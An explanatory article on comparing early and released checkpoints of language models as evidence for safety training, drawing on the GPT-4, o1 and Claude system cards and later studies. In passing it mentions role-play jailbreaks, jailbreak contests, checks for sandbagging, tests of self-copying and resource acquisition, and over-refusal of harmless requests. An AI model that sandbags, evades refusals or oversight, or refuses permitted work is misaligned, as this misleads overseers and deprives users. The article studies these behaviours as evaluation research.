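# Comparing early and released versions of an AI model as evidence for safety training

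## What an early-versus-released comparison is: the GPT-4 example

An early-versus-released comparison is a safety test in which an AI developer gives the same risky requests to an early version of a language model and to the version released to the public, then counts how often each gives a harmful answer. If the released version does so less often, the developer presents the drop as the effect of safety training, the part of training meant to stop harmful answers and actions. Safety training in this sense does not include filters that block requests before they reach the model, or monitoring of what users do.

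The best-known case dates from March 2023, when the American company OpenAI released its model GPT-4 along with a system card, a report in which a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. The *GPT-4 System Card* shows pairs of answers to requests for help with something dangerous, with a compliant reply from an early GPT-4 beside a polite refusal from the released version. Although newer models overtook GPT-4 long ago, its card is still worth reading closely, partly because it shows the method in a simple form and partly because readers can easily assume that its most quoted numbers come from a comparison that OpenAI did not publish.

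### How one model comes to have several versions

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little. During training, developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints or snapshots, which they can later run just like the finished model. The "early model" in a comparison is the checkpoint the developer chooses as the "before" version.

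OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict the next word in documents, using text from the internet and text it had licensed. A model at this stage is called a base model. It has most of the knowledge it will ever have. But according to OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4, a base model can respond to a question in ways far from what the user intended, and it needs a carefully worded prompt to answer at all.

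In the next stage, OpenAI trains the model to follow instructions. Human trainers write examples of good replies, and the model learns to imitate them. Trainers then rank several replies to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI uses these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly a typical trainer would rate a given reply. It then trains GPT-4 further so that its replies get higher predicted ratings. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

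Much of the safety training happens inside that same procedure. OpenAI instructed its contractors to reward refusals of certain kinds of request, and it added a second reward signal from an automatic grader that applies written rules. The model therefore learns helpfulness and caution through the same procedure and partly from the same data, so this training has no natural point at which a developer could save a checkpoint that is fully helpful but has learned no caution. A developer who wants such a model, which researchers call a helpful-only model, has to make it deliberately, by leaving out the training to refuse harmful requests or by undoing it.

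### GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent the months before release testing and altering it. The GPT-4 system card focuses on two versions. GPT-4-early was fine-tuned to follow instructions, and GPT-4-launch is the version released to users after more training for helpfulness and harmlessness. When OpenAI discusses GPT-4's risks, it often describes the behaviour of GPT-4-early because this version shows the risks with "minimal safety mitigations" applied.

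OpenAI did not use the base model as its starting point, even though nobody had yet trained that model to refuse anything. It had engaged more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk, to attack the model and look for failures, a practice known as red teaming. A footnote explains that these experts had difficulty getting the base model to produce the behaviour they were looking for. A base model that wanders off the question will also give few usable harmful answers, so its results may look good for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.

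Choosing GPT-4-early solved that problem but had a drawback, because the model was already too cautious in some ways. OpenAI reports that it tended to hedge too much and to refuse harmless requests, which is usually called over-refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the system card, gives an example in which a user asks where to find cheap cigarettes. The early version declines, while the later one lists some places to buy them and adds a health warning. But when asked how to make a bomb, the early version begins to answer and the later one refuses. The early model was therefore too strict with one request and too lax with another. The later training changed, in part, which requests the model refused, and a count of refusals alone would not show that.

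The gap between the two versions therefore does not measure everything OpenAI did to make GPT-4 safe. It leaves out any caution GPT-4-early had already learned, because GPT-4-launch shares it. It also leaves out work done before either version existed. For example, OpenAI had removed some erotic text from the base model's training data, and both versions would share any benefit from that.

### The side-by-side examples

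The figure most readers remember has seven pairs of answers. The requests concern killing many people on a tiny budget, making a dangerous chemical at home, buying unlicensed guns, hiding self-harm, threatening someone with sexual violence, wording an antisemitic message so that Twitter would not remove it, and laundering money without detection. According to the caption, GPT-4-early produced harmful content in response to all seven. GPT-4-launch refused six and answered the request for the antisemitic message with a statement of dislike for people who follow Judaism. OpenAI included that failure in the figure, above a note that the launch model still had limitations.

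Six more pairs elsewhere in the card give less clear-cut results. Three concern propaganda: recruiting for a terrorist group, writing a profile for a white nationalist, and frightening women away from abortion clinics. GPT-4-launch refused all three. The other three concern bias. GPT-4-launch declined to write jokes about a disabled Muslim man. It did write a program that scores attractiveness by gender and race, with caveats, and OpenAI concedes that caveats can be too weak to discourage unsafe use. The last prompt asked who was getting married. GPT-4-early invented couples, each of them a man and a woman, which OpenAI offers as an example of bias. GPT-4-launch replied that it could not give information about individuals, which breaks no policy but is not very useful.

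OpenAI says the examples throughout the card are "cherry picked" to illustrate particular concerns and are "not zero-shot". A zero-shot prompt contains only the request, with no worked examples before it, so the model may have received more than the printed request. A language model also usually picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt the next time. Under the cigarette example, OpenAI warns that the model may not always give the replies shown.

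A pair of answers can show only that GPT-4-early gave a harmful reply at least once and that GPT-4-launch refused the same request at least once. That is enough for some purposes. For example, a single set of working instructions for making a dangerous chemical proves that the model was able to write them. But six refusals out of seven do not amount to a refusal rate of 86%, because the seven prompts are ones on which the early model is known to have failed, not a sample of requests. Selecting prompts this way biases the comparison, as a later section explains.

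### What OpenAI measured, and against what

In the card, OpenAI writes that the training methods it describes made GPT-4 safer than versions of the model without them. In the next sentence, it reports an 82% fall in the model's tendency to respond to requests for disallowed content. That fall is relative to GPT-3.5, the previous generation of OpenAI's models, though a hurried reader will take it as evidence for the sentence before it. Nearly all the card's measured safety claims use the same baseline.

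| What OpenAI measured | Result for GPT-4 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to respond to disallowed requests | 82% lower | GPT-3.5 |
| Replies to sensitive requests (medical advice, self-harm) that follow policy | 29% more often | GPT-3.5 |
| Toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence snippets from the web | 0.73% | GPT-3.5, at 6.48% |
| Avoiding false claims about the world | 19 percentage points higher | Latest GPT-3.5 |
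| Avoiding invented details when working from a supplied text | 29 percentage points higher | Latest GPT-3.5 |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | About 60% | "An earlier version", at about 30% |

The chart of incorrect behaviour that accompanies the first two claims has bars for two GPT-3.5-generation models and GPT-4, but not for GPT-4-early, so the card contains no rate for the early version on harmful requests. As far as a reader can check, OpenAI's statement that GPT-4-launch is "significantly safer" than GPT-4-early rests on the hand-picked pairs.

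The comparison with GPT-3.5 is useful to someone deciding whether to move from the old product to the new one, but it is weak evidence about safety training. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out of separate training runs, and GPT-4 was much more capable. The fall in toxic text from 6.48% to 0.73% could be partly due to safety training, different data, or a better understanding of prompts, and the two percentages don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI's product page names GPT-3.5 as the baseline for the 82% figure, but it puts that figure directly after the statement that OpenAI spent six months making GPT-4 safer, which makes it easy to attribute the whole drop to those six months.

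Relative percentages like this also don't show the underlying rates. The product page describes GPT-4 as 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual responses, while the Technical Report puts it 19 percentage points ahead on OpenAI's internal factuality tests. Both can be true. If they describe the same tests, GPT-3.5 scored about 47.5% and GPT-4 about 66.5%, which is a gain of 19 points, or 40% of GPT-3.5's score. OpenAI doesn't give the two rates behind the 82% figure in its text. An 82% fall could take a model from 50% to 9% or from 5% to 0.9%, and those would be very different models to release.

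The exception in the table is TruthfulQA, a test in which the model has to pick the true answer from a list that includes popular falsehoods. OpenAI compares GPT-4 with an earlier version on this test and finds that accuracy about doubles, but it does not name the earlier version. It was probably the base model and not GPT-4-early, because the chart beside the claim plots the GPT-4 base model and the finished GPT-4. OpenAI adds in the Technical Report that the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 and that the large gain came after human feedback. OpenAI also says it had not checked whether the human-feedback data contained TruthfulQA questions, which would have inflated the result. The test measures truthfulness and not whether a model will help someone launder money.

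In the Foundation Model Transparency Index's *OpenAI* (2024), a Stanford University scorecard on OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-4, the assessors gave the company credit for demonstrating its safety measures and evaluating them quantitatively. They gave no credit for reproducible evaluations, because they found no information on the data behind them. They also concluded that third parties could not assess the measures, because nobody outside OpenAI had access to GPT-4-early. The credit for quantitative evaluation seems generous, since few of the numbers compare one version of GPT-4 with another. The complaint about access is harder to dispute, and it applies to any comparison in which only the developer can run the early model.

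OpenAI continued to compare new models with older products. Its *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, compares GPT-4.5 on harmful-request tests with GPT-4o and o1, which were already in public use. The card names the sets of prompts and gives a rate for each model, which is an improvement on a bare "82%", but the comparison is still between products.

### The comparison as a quantity

A proper early-versus-released comparison produces a number, and writing the number out makes it plain what has to stay fixed. Begin with the grader, which is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether an answer breaks the policy under test. For its own tests on hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, OpenAI used a mixture of classifiers and human analysis. The violation rate V of a model is the share of its answers that the grader marks as violations:

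V = answers marked as violations ÷ answers graded

The result of the comparison is the difference

D = V(early model) − V(released model)

where both rates come from the same set of prompts, the same grader and the same settings. The settings include any standing instructions placed ahead of the user's request, the degree of randomness in the model's choice of words, the number of answers drawn for each prompt, and whether filters are switched on.

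In a hypothetical example, a developer gives 400 harmful requests to each version and collects one answer per request. The grader marks 140 of the early model's answers and 12 of the released model's as violations. The violation rates are 35% and 3%, so D is 32 percentage points. D depends on the requests, the grader and the settings. The same two models would give a different but equally valid D with easier requests or a stricter grader.

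The condition about settings can be hard to meet. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, again shows early answers beside launch answers. It also charts progress in refusing disallowed prompts, which the caption attributes to both extra safety training data and "system level mitigations". A rise in refusals measured this way describes the product as a whole. If a filter catches a request that the model would have answered, D taken across the two set-ups overstates what the training achieved.

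The same card also gives the share of answers to risky prompts that are refusals. This share and the violation rate need not add up to 100%, because a model can answer a risky prompt safely without refusing, for instance by giving a worried person sensible medical information.

D doesn't account for refusals of harmless requests, as the cigarette example showed. A model that refused every request would have a violation rate of zero, and therefore the largest possible D, but it would be useless. A developer can address this by also testing both versions on harmless prompts and reporting the share each refuses, its over-refusal rate, next to D. Suppose the developer in the invented case adds 400 harmless requests, and the early model refuses 32 (8%) while the released model refuses 52 (13%). Readers can then weigh the 32-point gain on harmful requests against the 5-point loss on harmless ones.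 OpenAI reports both kinds of result in its card for GPT-4.5. On its standard set, the model scores 0.99 for avoiding unsafe answers but only 0.71 for avoiding over-refusal.

### Three uses

Developers make these comparisons for three purposes, and each draws on a different part of the formula.

One purpose of the comparison is to show what safety training did. This is the use that needs D itself, and it is the most demanding, because every other difference between the two versions also affects D. D doesn't show whether the released model is safe enough, since a D of 32 points is compatible with a final violation rate of 3% or 30%. For release decisions, the "after" result is what counts, and by August 2024 OpenAI had a rule to that effect. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) allows deployment only of models whose risk score after safety measures is "medium" or below.

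A second purpose is to show what the model could do without its safety training. For this purpose, V(early) matters on its own, as does the content of the harmful answers, so the hand-picked examples are especially useful. OpenAI writes at the end of the GPT-4 card that fine-tuning can change how a model behaves while its underlying capabilities, including the potential to generate harmful content, "remain latent". If that is right, the early model's answers show what a user might get from the released model by getting around its refusals. The card includes examples of users doing this with prompts that told the model to play a role.

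An early model can still understate the danger. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, access to several early versions of GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The versions it tried were ineffective at this. The centre never had the final version, which OpenAI acknowledges could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Weaknesses in both areas had helped hold the earlier versions back. GPT-4-early was therefore a fair guide to what GPT-4 would agree to do with its refusals largely absent, but an outdated guide to the most GPT-4 could do.

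The remaining purpose is to steer training while it is still going on. OpenAI says it built its automatic tests to evaluate different checkpoints during training. A developer using them this way follows V from one checkpoint to the next to see whether the latest change helped. Red teaming also steered GPT-4's training. Experts attacked early versions, OpenAI trained on what they found, and the experts attacked again. For example, after experts got the model to give instructions for making dangerous chemicals, OpenAI collected extra data to teach it to refuse such requests. One of the seven pairs in the card's best-known figure is about synthesizing a dangerous chemical at home, so at least one of the successes shown there comes from an area where OpenAI had looked for failures and trained against them.

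## Choosing the two models and checking that the second is the one released

The developer can use at least five kinds of model as the early model, and the size of D depends heavily on which one. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have also both published some results for released models that were measured on earlier checkpoints, even though the released model should be easier to identify because it is the one users receive.

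### Candidates for the early model

The invented developer's released model broke policy in 3% of its answers to 400 harmful requests. The table shows how five different early models might respond to the same requests.

| Model on the "before" side | Violation rate | D against the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 17 points |
| Early instruction-tuned model | 35% | 32 points |
| Helpful-only model | 92% | 89 points |
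| Near-final checkpoint | 4% | 1 point |
| Previous release | 9% | 6 points |

A developer who wanted an impressive figure could choose the helpful-only model and report a drop of 89 points. All five figures would be correct, but they measure different things.

The base model's rate is low here because many of its answers miss the question, a problem OpenAI's red teamers also had with the GPT-4 base model. A developer can keep a base model on topic by putting a few sample questions and answers before each request, but then the two models no longer run under the same settings. The gap between their rates also combines two opposing effects, since learning to follow instructions raises the violation rate by making harmful answers more usable, while learning to refuse lowers it.

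An early instruction-tuned model gives usable answers, so the gap between it and the released model is easier to interpret. As with GPT-4-early, though, the gap excludes any caution the early model had already learned and includes the effects of training unrelated to safety.

A near-final checkpoint has already been through nearly all the safety training. The 1-point gap in the table therefore suggests that the last adjustments changed little, not that safety training as a whole had little effect. Near-final checkpoints are more useful as evidence about the released model. If one behaves like the released model on a sample of tests, the developer has some reason to think that the checkpoint's other results still hold for the release.

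The previous release is the baseline that OpenAI used for most of GPT-4's published figures. It often comes from a separate training run, and it can change without changing its name. In the system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) reported that GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 71.3% of the time on a difficult set of disallowed requests. Eight weeks later, in the card for o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported 80% for GPT-4o on a set with the same name. Another model, o1-mini, scored 93% both times, which suggests that GPT-4o had changed and the test had not. OpenAI warns in the later card that its figures for live products come from the latest versions of those products. The o1 model scored 92%, so its violation rate was about 21 points lower than GPT-4o's in the first card but only 12 points lower than GPT-4o's in the second.

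### Helpful-only models and OpenAI's "pre-mitigation" scores

Developers need helpful-only models because when a released model refuses a task, such as running a propaganda campaign, testers can't learn how well it could have done it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the fully trained model refused the tasks in a test of this kind. Anthropic also tested the helpful-only version, which fell well short of the ability needed to run an influence operation on its own. Testing both models therefore gave two separate reasons for reassurance.

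OpenAI made a similar distinction in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. When OpenAI released o1, it used the framework to give each model a "pre-mitigation" and a "post-mitigation" rating, from low to critical, in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, the ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI defined a pre-mitigation model as a research version that it does not release, with different post-training (the training that follows the base-model stage) and without the additional safety training of the public version. Under the rule in the GPT-4o card, OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation rating was medium or below. It could continue developing a model only if that rating was high or below.

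The difference between a model's risk ratings before and after mitigation means very little. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, rated the pre-mitigation o1 as medium risk overall. It gave the post-mitigation model the same ratings "to err on the side of caution", and did the same for o3-mini. The difference is zero in both cases because the committee chose not to give credit for the safety training, whatever its effect. The ratings are also broad bands, so a model could become much safer without its rating changing.

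OpenAI dropped the paired ratings when it revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the revised framework, it set thresholds for what a model can do and assessed separately whether the safeguards were adequate. The terms therefore appear mainly in system cards from 2024 and early 2025.

OpenAI's description of "pre-mitigation" changed even within that period. In the o1 card, OpenAI described a model without the additional safety training. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI added that it actively trains such models to be helpful, which includes not refusing even when the answer would be unsafe. Training the early model not to refuse can raise D. Suppose a model with ordinary instruction training and no safety training gives harmful answers to 70% of the test requests, and extra training against refusals raises that to 92%. If the released model's rate is 3%, comparing it with the 92%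 model gives a D of 89 points. The extra training accounts for 22 of those points, and safety training accounts for at most the other 67.

A helpful-only model can also be less capable than the released one, although testers often use it to find the worst case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes two long tests in which the model works through the steps of acquiring a dangerous virus. On one, the final models scored higher than their helpful-only versions, and Opus 4 reached 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as a sign of dangerous ability. Anthropic does not explain the gap, but either removing a model's refusals or ending its training early could plausibly make it somewhat less capable.

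Sonnet 4's refusals interfered with the other virology test, so Anthropic used a helpful-only model for part of the task and reported a combined score of 0.635. OpenAI similarly plotted the better result of the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation models in one chart of o1's success on tasks that require a series of actions. Both methods make sense for finding the highest level of danger, but neither figure belongs in a before-and-after comparison because it may not describe either model.

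### Anthropic's tests of several snapshots

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, repeatedly during training. It ran its tests of catastrophic-risk abilities on several snapshots that had been through broad safety training, several helpful-only snapshots, and the final release candidates. It generally ran every test on every snapshot, with and without the model's extended reasoning mode where possible.

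Testing one snapshot would not have been enough, because some did better on weapons questions and others did better on hacking or on working autonomously. Anthropic therefore collected the scores from all the snapshots into a report for the people who decide on release: the chief executive, the board, the Responsible Scaling Officer (who oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risk), and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body). The published card instead gives results for the final model unless it states otherwise.

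Suppose three snapshots score 40%, 55% and 48% on a biology test and 41%, 22% and 30% on a hacking test. Decision-makers who plan around the best results would use 55% for biology and 41% for hacking, although no snapshot achieved both. This is a sensible precaution because further training or a determined user might combine the two abilities, but it tends to overstate any one snapshot's ability. Test scores also vary by chance, and the highest of several is more likely than the others to have benefited from luck. A developer calculating D should therefore choose one early model before looking at the results.

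Despite this process, Anthropic ran one trial on an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4, which it thought was probably less capable than the final model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the internet alone and others with Claude as well. The groups with Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as those without, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic regards as acceptable. Anthropic did not expect further testing to change its conclusion.

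Anthropic still tested several snapshots in 2026. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's account of a check for refusals and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-ability tests on two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only one, then had another Claude model look through them for signs of either behavior.

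In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it generally evaluates several snapshots and bases its decision on the release candidate together with the trends during training. The 2025 description of the process mentioned collecting the scores of every snapshot for decision-makers. The 2026 description does not, but that isn't enough to conclude that the practice had ended. Outside organisations sometimes also test early snapshots, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.

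### The o1 system card

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. Readers of its system card soon noticed that on several tests of dangerous ability o1 seemed worse than o1-preview, which had been out since September. For example, OpenAI gave the models hacking exercises at three levels of difficulty, with 12 attempts at each exercise. The o1 model solved 46% of the high-school exercises, 13% of the college ones and 13% of the professional ones, while o1-preview solved 50%, 25% and 16%. The analyst Dylan Patel asked on social media what OpenAI had done to make the new model worse.

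An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon replied that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions than the released version. He wrote that the released o1 was better than o1-preview in every meaningful way, and that he was not sure why OpenAI had not communicated this better. When someone asked why the company did not use the current version and revise the card, the answer was that progress was very rapid and that the tests were meant to certify that models are not dangerous, not to show off what they can do.

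Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, argued that this explanation made the problem worse. He had already drafted a review of the card when he realised that many of its numbers did not describe the released model. OpenAI had published the card alongside o1, under o1's name, as evidence that it had checked o1 for dangerous abilities, but had done much of the checking on a weaker model. He also could not tell who, if anyone, had tested o1 pro, which was released at about the same time. He asked OpenAI on 11 December which results reflected the released models, and had received no substantive answer by the afternoon of the 13th.

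On 19 December, OpenAI added a section to the card that named two checkpoints, "o1-near-final-checkpoint" and "o1-dec5-release", and listed which tests it had run on each. Both came from the same base model, and the second had what OpenAI called incremental improvements in following instructions and formats. OpenAI judged that the earlier results on severe risks still applied. Readers can use the list to check Mowshowitz's reading test by test.

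| Tests in the o1 card | Checkpoint according to OpenAI | How Mowshowitz read them |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed requests, jailbreaks, invented facts | Released version of 5 December | Not the released version |
| Safety of the model's written reasoning | Released version of 5 December | No view on the version |
| Side-by-side ratings by outside red teamers | Near-final checkpoint | Unsure |
| METR's tests of autonomous work | An earlier checkpoint | Probably the released version |
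| Preparedness tests, including hacking and weapons | Near-final checkpoint | Not the released version |

Mowshowitz was right about the Preparedness tests, which prompted the complaint. OpenAI did include a warning in the card, though he wrote as if it hadn't. The warning was in the section on these tests in the original card, published on release day, where OpenAI (2024) described the model tested as o1 as "a near-final, post-mitigation model". It was easy to miss because the tables and charts label that model simply as o1.

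Mowshowitz was wrong about the ordinary safety tests, which, according to OpenAI's list, were run on the released o1. On the difficult set of disallowed requests, o1 avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time and o1-preview 93.4%. He attributed the lack of improvement to OpenAI testing the wrong checkpoint. He also noticed that o1 did worse than o1-preview on StrongREJECT, a collection of known jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals), and hoped that the released o1 had reversed this. Dismissing the whole card as out of date would have meant ignoring signs that the released model was no more cautious than its predecessor.

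METR, a non-profit organisation that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, had found that o1 could do about as well on its tasks as people given two hours for each. Mowshowitz assumed from this result that METR had tested the final model. METR corrected him, saying it had received an earlier checkpoint, which OpenAI had stated in the card from the start. METR got its result only after adapting the software that lets the model use tools, and it still judged about 70% of the remaining failures to be probably spurious. A good score is therefore not enough to tell which checkpoint was tested, because testers' efforts to get the best out of a model can make as much difference as a later round of training.

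OpenAI's list leaves some doubt about which version was used in some tests. It places the tests of the model's written reasoning under the released version, but the card's account of the main one, a search for deception, describes answers from o1-preview. The list also gives a single near-final checkpoint for all external red teaming, but OpenAI writes that outside red teamers had access to various snapshots from October to early December.

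The American and British AI safety institutes, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), had a similar difficulty when they tested o1. Their joint report introduces the model as a version released on 5 December, but its limitations section describes an early version that lacked the full set of mitigations and had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes changed their prompts and added ways to recover from errors, and they warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. The American institute found that the model solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best of the other models it tested.

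The o3-mini card, published on 31 January 2025, prevents this confusion with a short passage near the beginning. In it, OpenAI names a near-final checkpoint and the launched model, and states that red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants used the near-final checkpoint, while every other evaluation used the final model. Readers of the o1 card had waited two weeks for the equivalent information. One of the tables in the o3-mini card also gives the release date in the model's column heading.

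OpenAI says the near-final results remain valid for the released o3-mini, but it doesn't give side-by-side scores for the two checkpoints. In a public jailbreaking contest, 3.6% of attacks on the near-final o3-mini succeeded, compared with 1.9% for o1. Small changes in training could raise or lower a rate that low. A developer could support such a claim by running the same few hundred prompts on both checkpoints and publishing the two rates.

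### How the wrong checkpoint distorts the result

Tests on an earlier checkpoint tend to understate dangerous abilities, as the early tests of whether GPT-4 could copy itself may have done. The o1 checkpoint that OpenAI tested scored lower than o1-preview in the hacking exercises, which OpenAI attributed largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. OpenAI improved o1's instruction-following before release, so the released model would probably have scored higher. OpenAI rated o1's cybersecurity risk as low, and the published results don't show whether a higher score would have changed that rating.

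OpenAI describes all its Preparedness results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts or further training might reveal more capability. Mowshowitz objects that a decision to release a model needs an upper bound. No test can fully provide one, but testing an outdated checkpoint moves the estimate further from it, and this problem is easier to avoid than most of the others.

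Training after the measured checkpoint can make a model more or less cautious. Suppose the invented developer measures a violation rate of 35% for the early model and 3% for a near-final checkpoint, then spends the last two weeks before launch reducing over-refusal. If the released model's violation rate rises to 6%, the true D is 29 points, not 32. The error in D is only 3 points, but the product gives harmful answers twice as often as the developer reported. A final round of safety training could instead lower the rate to 1%, and the report would then make the product look worse than it is.

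A more capable model can also have a higher violation rate without being less cautious. In another jailbreaking contest, 6% of attempts to get harmful text out of o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI reviewed the answers and found that o1 wrote longer and more detailed replies once someone had got past its refusals, and the grader rated more of them as severe. A more capable final checkpoint might do worse than a near-final one for the same reason.

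More recent results from Britain's institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, show the same problem with a model's name. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed one of its cyber tests in 3 of 10 attempts. In May it reported 6 of 10 for another checkpoint of the same model. This is weak evidence that the two checkpoints differed in capability. If two equally capable checkpoints had nine successes between them in ten attempts each, the split would be at least this uneven about 37% of the time by chance. But the institute had tested two different models under one name, so anyone quoting either figure has to state which checkpoint it came from.

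### What a report should state about each model

A model's behavior can depend on its system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of the user's request, so a checkpoint's name doesn't fully describe what the testers ran. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with the system prompt from its chat website, claude.ai, and through its programming interface with no system prompt. Safety instructions in the website's prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations.

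A system prompt can also make up for something training failed to do. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, another of its 2026 models, had become worse in some of its responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. The company largely dealt with these problems by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, and planned to address them through training in later models. A comparison using the updated prompt could therefore hide most of the decline, though a business using the model through the API with its own instructions might still encounter it.

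Filters raise the same issue. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 gave harmful responses to 1.57% of clearly prohibited requests without additional safeguards and 1.24% with them. The safeguards blocked all the harmful answers on biology. The model was the same in both cases, so safety training does not explain the difference.

To isolate the effect of training, the developer should test both models with the same system prompt, or none, and no filters. It can then test the released model again exactly as users receive it. The table below shows how the invented developer might set out the details.

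| | Early model | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Saved on 3 March | Saved on 20 May, in use from 2 June |
| Base model | Same as the released model | Same as the early model |
| Training | Instruction-following, with no examples of refusals | Further instruction-following, then safety training |
| System prompt | None | None, then the product's own in a second run |
| Filters | Off | Off, then on in a second run |
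| Reasoning and tools | Extended reasoning off, no tools | Extended reasoning off, no tools |
| Tests | 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests | The same 800 requests in both runs |
| Changes since the tests | Not applicable | Update on 17 June, not yet tested |

If the early model is helpful-only, the training entry should also state whether the developer left out the safety training, removed its effects afterwards or trained the model not to refuse. If some tests used another checkpoint, that checkpoint needs its own column.

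The last row matters because a released model can go out of date almost as quickly as a near-final one. OpenAI launched an improved o1 on 17 December 2024, twelve days after the original. Two days later, it clarified the card and noted that the results did not cover the new version. Even the tests on "o1-dec5-release" therefore described a model that OpenAI had already updated.

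## Separating safety training from other changes between checkpoints

Even after identifying both models correctly and testing them under the same settings, the invented developer can't credit safety training with the whole drop from 35% to 3%. The released model also had more instruction-following training, which could have changed how often it gives harmful answers.

### The parts of the difference

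A model's ability and instruction following, as well as its caution, commonly change between an early checkpoint and a release. A model that has learned more chemistry can give a dangerous answer where its earlier version gave a wrong one, which raises the violation rate. But a more able model may also recognise a harmful request in disguise, which lowers the rate. Better instruction following makes harmful answers more usable, but it can also lower the rate by making a model more likely to obey a system prompt instruction to be careful.

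Answer length is another change to separate from safety training, as o1's jailbroken replies showed. The last is reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

To separate all this from safety training, the developer needs a third model, the control, which gets all the training that the released model got except the safety training. D then splits exactly in two:

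D = [V(early) − V(control)] + [V(control) − V(released)]

The first bracketed term is the effect of the other training, and the second is the effect of safety training. The table gives two hypothetical results for the control, both consistent with the developer's figures of 35% and 3%.

| | Early | Control | Released | Other training | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 35% | 48% | 3% | −13 points | 45 points |
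| Case B | 35% | 20% | 3% | 15 points | 17 points |

In case A, the extra instruction training made harmful answers more common, so D understates the effect of safety training. In case B, other training accounts for nearly half of the improvement. Someone who sees only the first and last models can't tell which case applies.

The effect of safety training can also depend on what other training the model receives. Suppose that in case A the developer also tries safety training alone on the early model, and the rate falls to 6%. Safety training then lowers the rate by 29 points without the extra instruction training and by 45 points with it. Both figures are correct, so a report has to state what other training the model had.

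### How large the other parts can be

The effect of reasoning mode is the easiest to measure, because some models let users switch it on and off without changing the parameters. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared the two modes in four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They used 1,636 harmful requests from two public collections, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, and took one answer per request. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the final answers.

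| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

No training took place between the two columns, so none of the gap can come from safety training. Chance could plausibly explain the gap for the largest model. When the grader's verdicts on the visible reasoning were also counted, the increase was larger at every size, ranging from 5.2 to 13.4 points. A developer who tested an early model with reasoning off and a released model with reasoning on could therefore understate the effect of safety training by several points.

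Long reasoning can also make a model look safer than it is if missing answers are counted as safe, since a model that never reaches an answer hasn't refused the request. Latif and colleagues found that VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, reached a final answer on only 765 of the 1,200 AILuminate requests, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the rate to 11.7%.

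The same study follows OLMo 3, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes checkpoints from each main stage of training. The institute trained two branches from one base model with 7 billion parameters. The Instruct branch answers directly, and the Think branch reasons first. Each branch went through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), preference training (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of unsafe final answers.

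| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (shared) | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Preference training | 5.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The unsafe rate doesn't fall steadily across checkpoints. On AILuminate, the finished Instruct model gave unsafe answers about twice as often as the fine-tuned checkpoint from the same branch. D is about 26 points when the base model is the "before" checkpoint, but −5 points when the fine-tuned checkpoint is used instead.

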